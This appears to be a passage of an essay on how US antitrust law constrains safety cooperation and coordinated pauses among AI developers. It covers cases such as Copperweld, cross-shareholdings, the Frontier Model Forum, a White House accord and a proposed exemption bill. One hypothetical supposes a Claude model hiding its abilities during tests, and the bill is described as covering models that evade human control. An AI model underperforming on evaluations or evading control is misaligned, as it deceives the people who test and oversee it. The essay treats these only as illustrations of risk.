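Endorsing an essay differs from promising to delay a model, and much of what the executives endorsed was government action. Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, but its value depends on what the companies were working on. If they were comparing ways to detect break-ins, the remark is weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show what their subscriptions would have offered without the alleged agreement. That looks difficult, since OpenAI presented a series of new products,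 including a personal assistant, eleven days after the filing (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). As far as is known, the court has not ruled on any of this.

Offering to compete less can be legally risky even if no competitor accepts. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose an end to a price war. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic was trying to prevent a disaster rather than raise prices, but it still publicly told its competitors the terms on which it would compete less.

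### Could ownership take the place of an agreement?

In *Copperweld* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns count as one company under section 1, so they cannot conspire with each other. Google can therefore tell its subsidiary Google DeepMind to delay a Gemini model without risk under section 1. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the combined company could delay both ChatGPT and Claude just as freely.

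A minority stake does not make two companies one under section 1 of the Sherman Act, so an agreement between Google and Anthropic to delay Gemini and Claude would be treated like an agreement between any other separate companies. The Supreme Court has not decided what stake short of full ownership would be enough to make them one, and lower courts have disagreed about majority stakes. But none of the known stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic comes close to a majority.

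Setting up a jointly owned company would not necessarily help either. In *American Needle* (2010), the Court held that American football teams could still conspire when they licensed their trademarks through a company they owned together, because each team was a separate business with its own interests. Courts would probably treat developers the same way if they gave a joint company the power to pause their separate models.

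Under these rules, a six-month agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down could be illegal per se, even though a merger that permanently ended their rivalry would get a full review of its harms and benefits. Antitrust lawyers distinguish the two because a merger can cut costs or combine skills, while a bare agreement to produce less usually just harms customers. But the authorities would almost certainly try to block a merger of the two leading independent developers under section 7.

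The profit channel is the only way a minority stake can slow a company down without creating a problem under section 1. Google can compete a little less hard against Anthropic, which it partly owns, without any agreement. But Anthropic then has no promise from Google, so it can't safely slow down in response.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which might put them in a good position to broker a pause, but doing so could break competition law. If Amazon asked each developer to delay its next model on condition that the other did too, and both went along, a court could find a conspiracy like the one at Toys "R" Us, with Amazon as a member. A director on both boards would link the developers most directly, but section 8 of the Clayton Act bars that arrangement.

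Shared investors could still pass safety warnings between developers. Suppose Amazon learns that a new Claude model hides its abilities during tests, and that Anthropic will delay the launch by two months to fix this. If Amazon told OpenAI, the warning would help OpenAI's safety researchers, but news of the delay would help its sales team at least as much. Amazon also sells its own models and could use both facts. Delivery Hero and Glovo show how easily an investor's access to information can lead to collusion. The two developers' safety teams could instead share the warning directly, with lawyers checking what they exchange, which would carry less risk and would not require anyone to own shares.

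OpenAI's charter contains a promise that is a good test of these rules. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But the other project would have to accept its help, and the charter says that OpenAI will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". A court might see such an agreement as two competitors agreeing that one of them will leave the market.

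Owning shares in the other project would not fix this. If OpenAI bought 20% of a safer competitor, it would have more reason to help, but the two would still be separate companies, and section 7 would also apply to the purchase. A full merger would satisfy *Copperweld* if the authorities allowed it.

Shared ownership would mainly affect which investors objected if OpenAI stopped competing and helped Anthropic. Amazon might well gain, because it has a far larger interest in Anthropic than in OpenAI. Microsoft, which owns around a quarter of OpenAI and almost none of Anthropic, would lose heavily. These differences may never matter, because OpenAI's charter does not define a safety-conscious project or say who decides when one is close to success. OpenAI could therefore delay acting on its promise indefinitely without breaking it.

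### What developers already share

The main channel for safety cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It supports independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, though it has published few details. Three members (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) own shares in at least one other member. SpaceX, which has no known stake in any member, does not belong to the forum, nor does any start-up.

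OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may be the reason. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would show each company what the other was about to launch.

The best evidence that the law discourages cooperation concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. They could compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use to detect it. But Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, and that they had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty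 and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony and reports that employees of leading developers often say the same in private.

The companies have strong commercial reasons to stop the copying, so if fear of the law prevents them from cooperating even here, it probably also prevents cooperation that would cost them sales. But most of the evidence comes from people who want the law changed. The analysis in Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also hinder cooperation, and a company that doesn't want to help its competitors can easily use legal risk as an excuse.

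Distillation also affects racing between countries. Meserole testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of copying. Developers could protect some of the lead by releasing new models only to trusted customers at first. But if several developers have similar models, a foreign company needs access to only one of the models. The restriction therefore works only if all of those developers adopt it, and an agreement to do so would be a limit on output.

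The same problem affects testing before release. A recent executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models. A developer might be willing to give 90 days if its rivals did too, but not if they would launch two months earlier. This is racing on a small scale. The developers could end it with a short agreement, but their lawyers would probably advise them not to sign one.

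### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to strong internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already doing much of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

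The accord probably creates little risk under section 1, because each company can hire its own auditor and release its models whenever it likes. For the same reason, it does little to reduce racing. Amodei called it only "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that the country needed regulation, legal liability and a change in "the race dynamics".

The antitrust risk would grow if the companies also used the accord to choose the same auditor and agree to pause when it found a problem. That arrangement would be close to Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor. Trump's signature would not protect them. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval did not give them immunity, because only Congress could grant immunity.

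Other critics worry about competitors that did not sign the accord. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that the largest developers are positioning themselves to write the safety rules and can absorb compliance costs that would hurt smaller companies. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. Any of those attorneys general could bring their own antitrust case.

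### Attempts to change the law

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. Until December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC had guidelines on how they judged collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones", including one for joint research that left at least three other independently controlled research efforts. With five frontier developers, two could have worked together and still left three others. But a pause by two developers out of five does little, and the guidelines did not protect agreements that were illegal per se.

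The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and RAND, the Mercatus Center, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others asked for guidance on AI safety. The agencies had issued none when Just Security published its analysis that summer, and no result of the inquiry is publicly known. New guidance would help lawyers approve the exchange of safety information, but it would not stop customers from suing, as the *Buist* plaintiffs did.

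Some antitrust lawyers think developers can already coordinate enough on safety under existing law. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins says that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). One route that Felstead discusses is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason and limits liability to actual damages for companies that notify the agencies. It fits joint safety testing well, but it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so it would not cover a pause on releases.

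In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a broader bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information about serious AI risks, such as models that evade human control or help with weapons. To reduce those risks, they could also agree to delay developing or releasing AI, if they first notified the Department of Justice in writing.

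The bill borrows from a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, but that law has no equivalent of the joint delay. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The Department of Justice could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. The Law Reform Institute advised the bill's sponsors, and its earlier proposal was written by the same people as the Just Security analysis. Congress is not known to have passed the bill.

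The developers asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the administration has been hostile to the request. Officials called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In September Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His doubt has some basis, because a law that ordered everyone to slow down would make the exemption unnecessary. But such a law could take years, and the developers say the danger is growing now.

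Critics have some historical support. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution to delay better exhaust controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. AI developers could likewise agree on a testing standard and then use it as an excuse not to test further. Felstead shares some of this concern and opposes a general exemption for developers.

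The Schiff bill's "exclusive purpose" rule would make a disguised cartel hard to defend, but companies would only have to notify the government of a delay, without waiting for approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. It expressly rules out price-fixing and market division when companies share information, but not when they agree to a delay. The notices would not be public, so customers might not learn of an agreement in time to challenge it.

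The rule would also make minority stakes a disadvantage for companies that wanted to cooperate. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models for three months because of a newly discovered danger. A plaintiff could point out that Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and might profit if the delay cost OpenAI its customers. Google would then have to prove that its shares had almost nothing to do with the decision. That would be much easier if it had already sold them, so stricter treatment of minority stakes could make a joint pause easier to defend in court.
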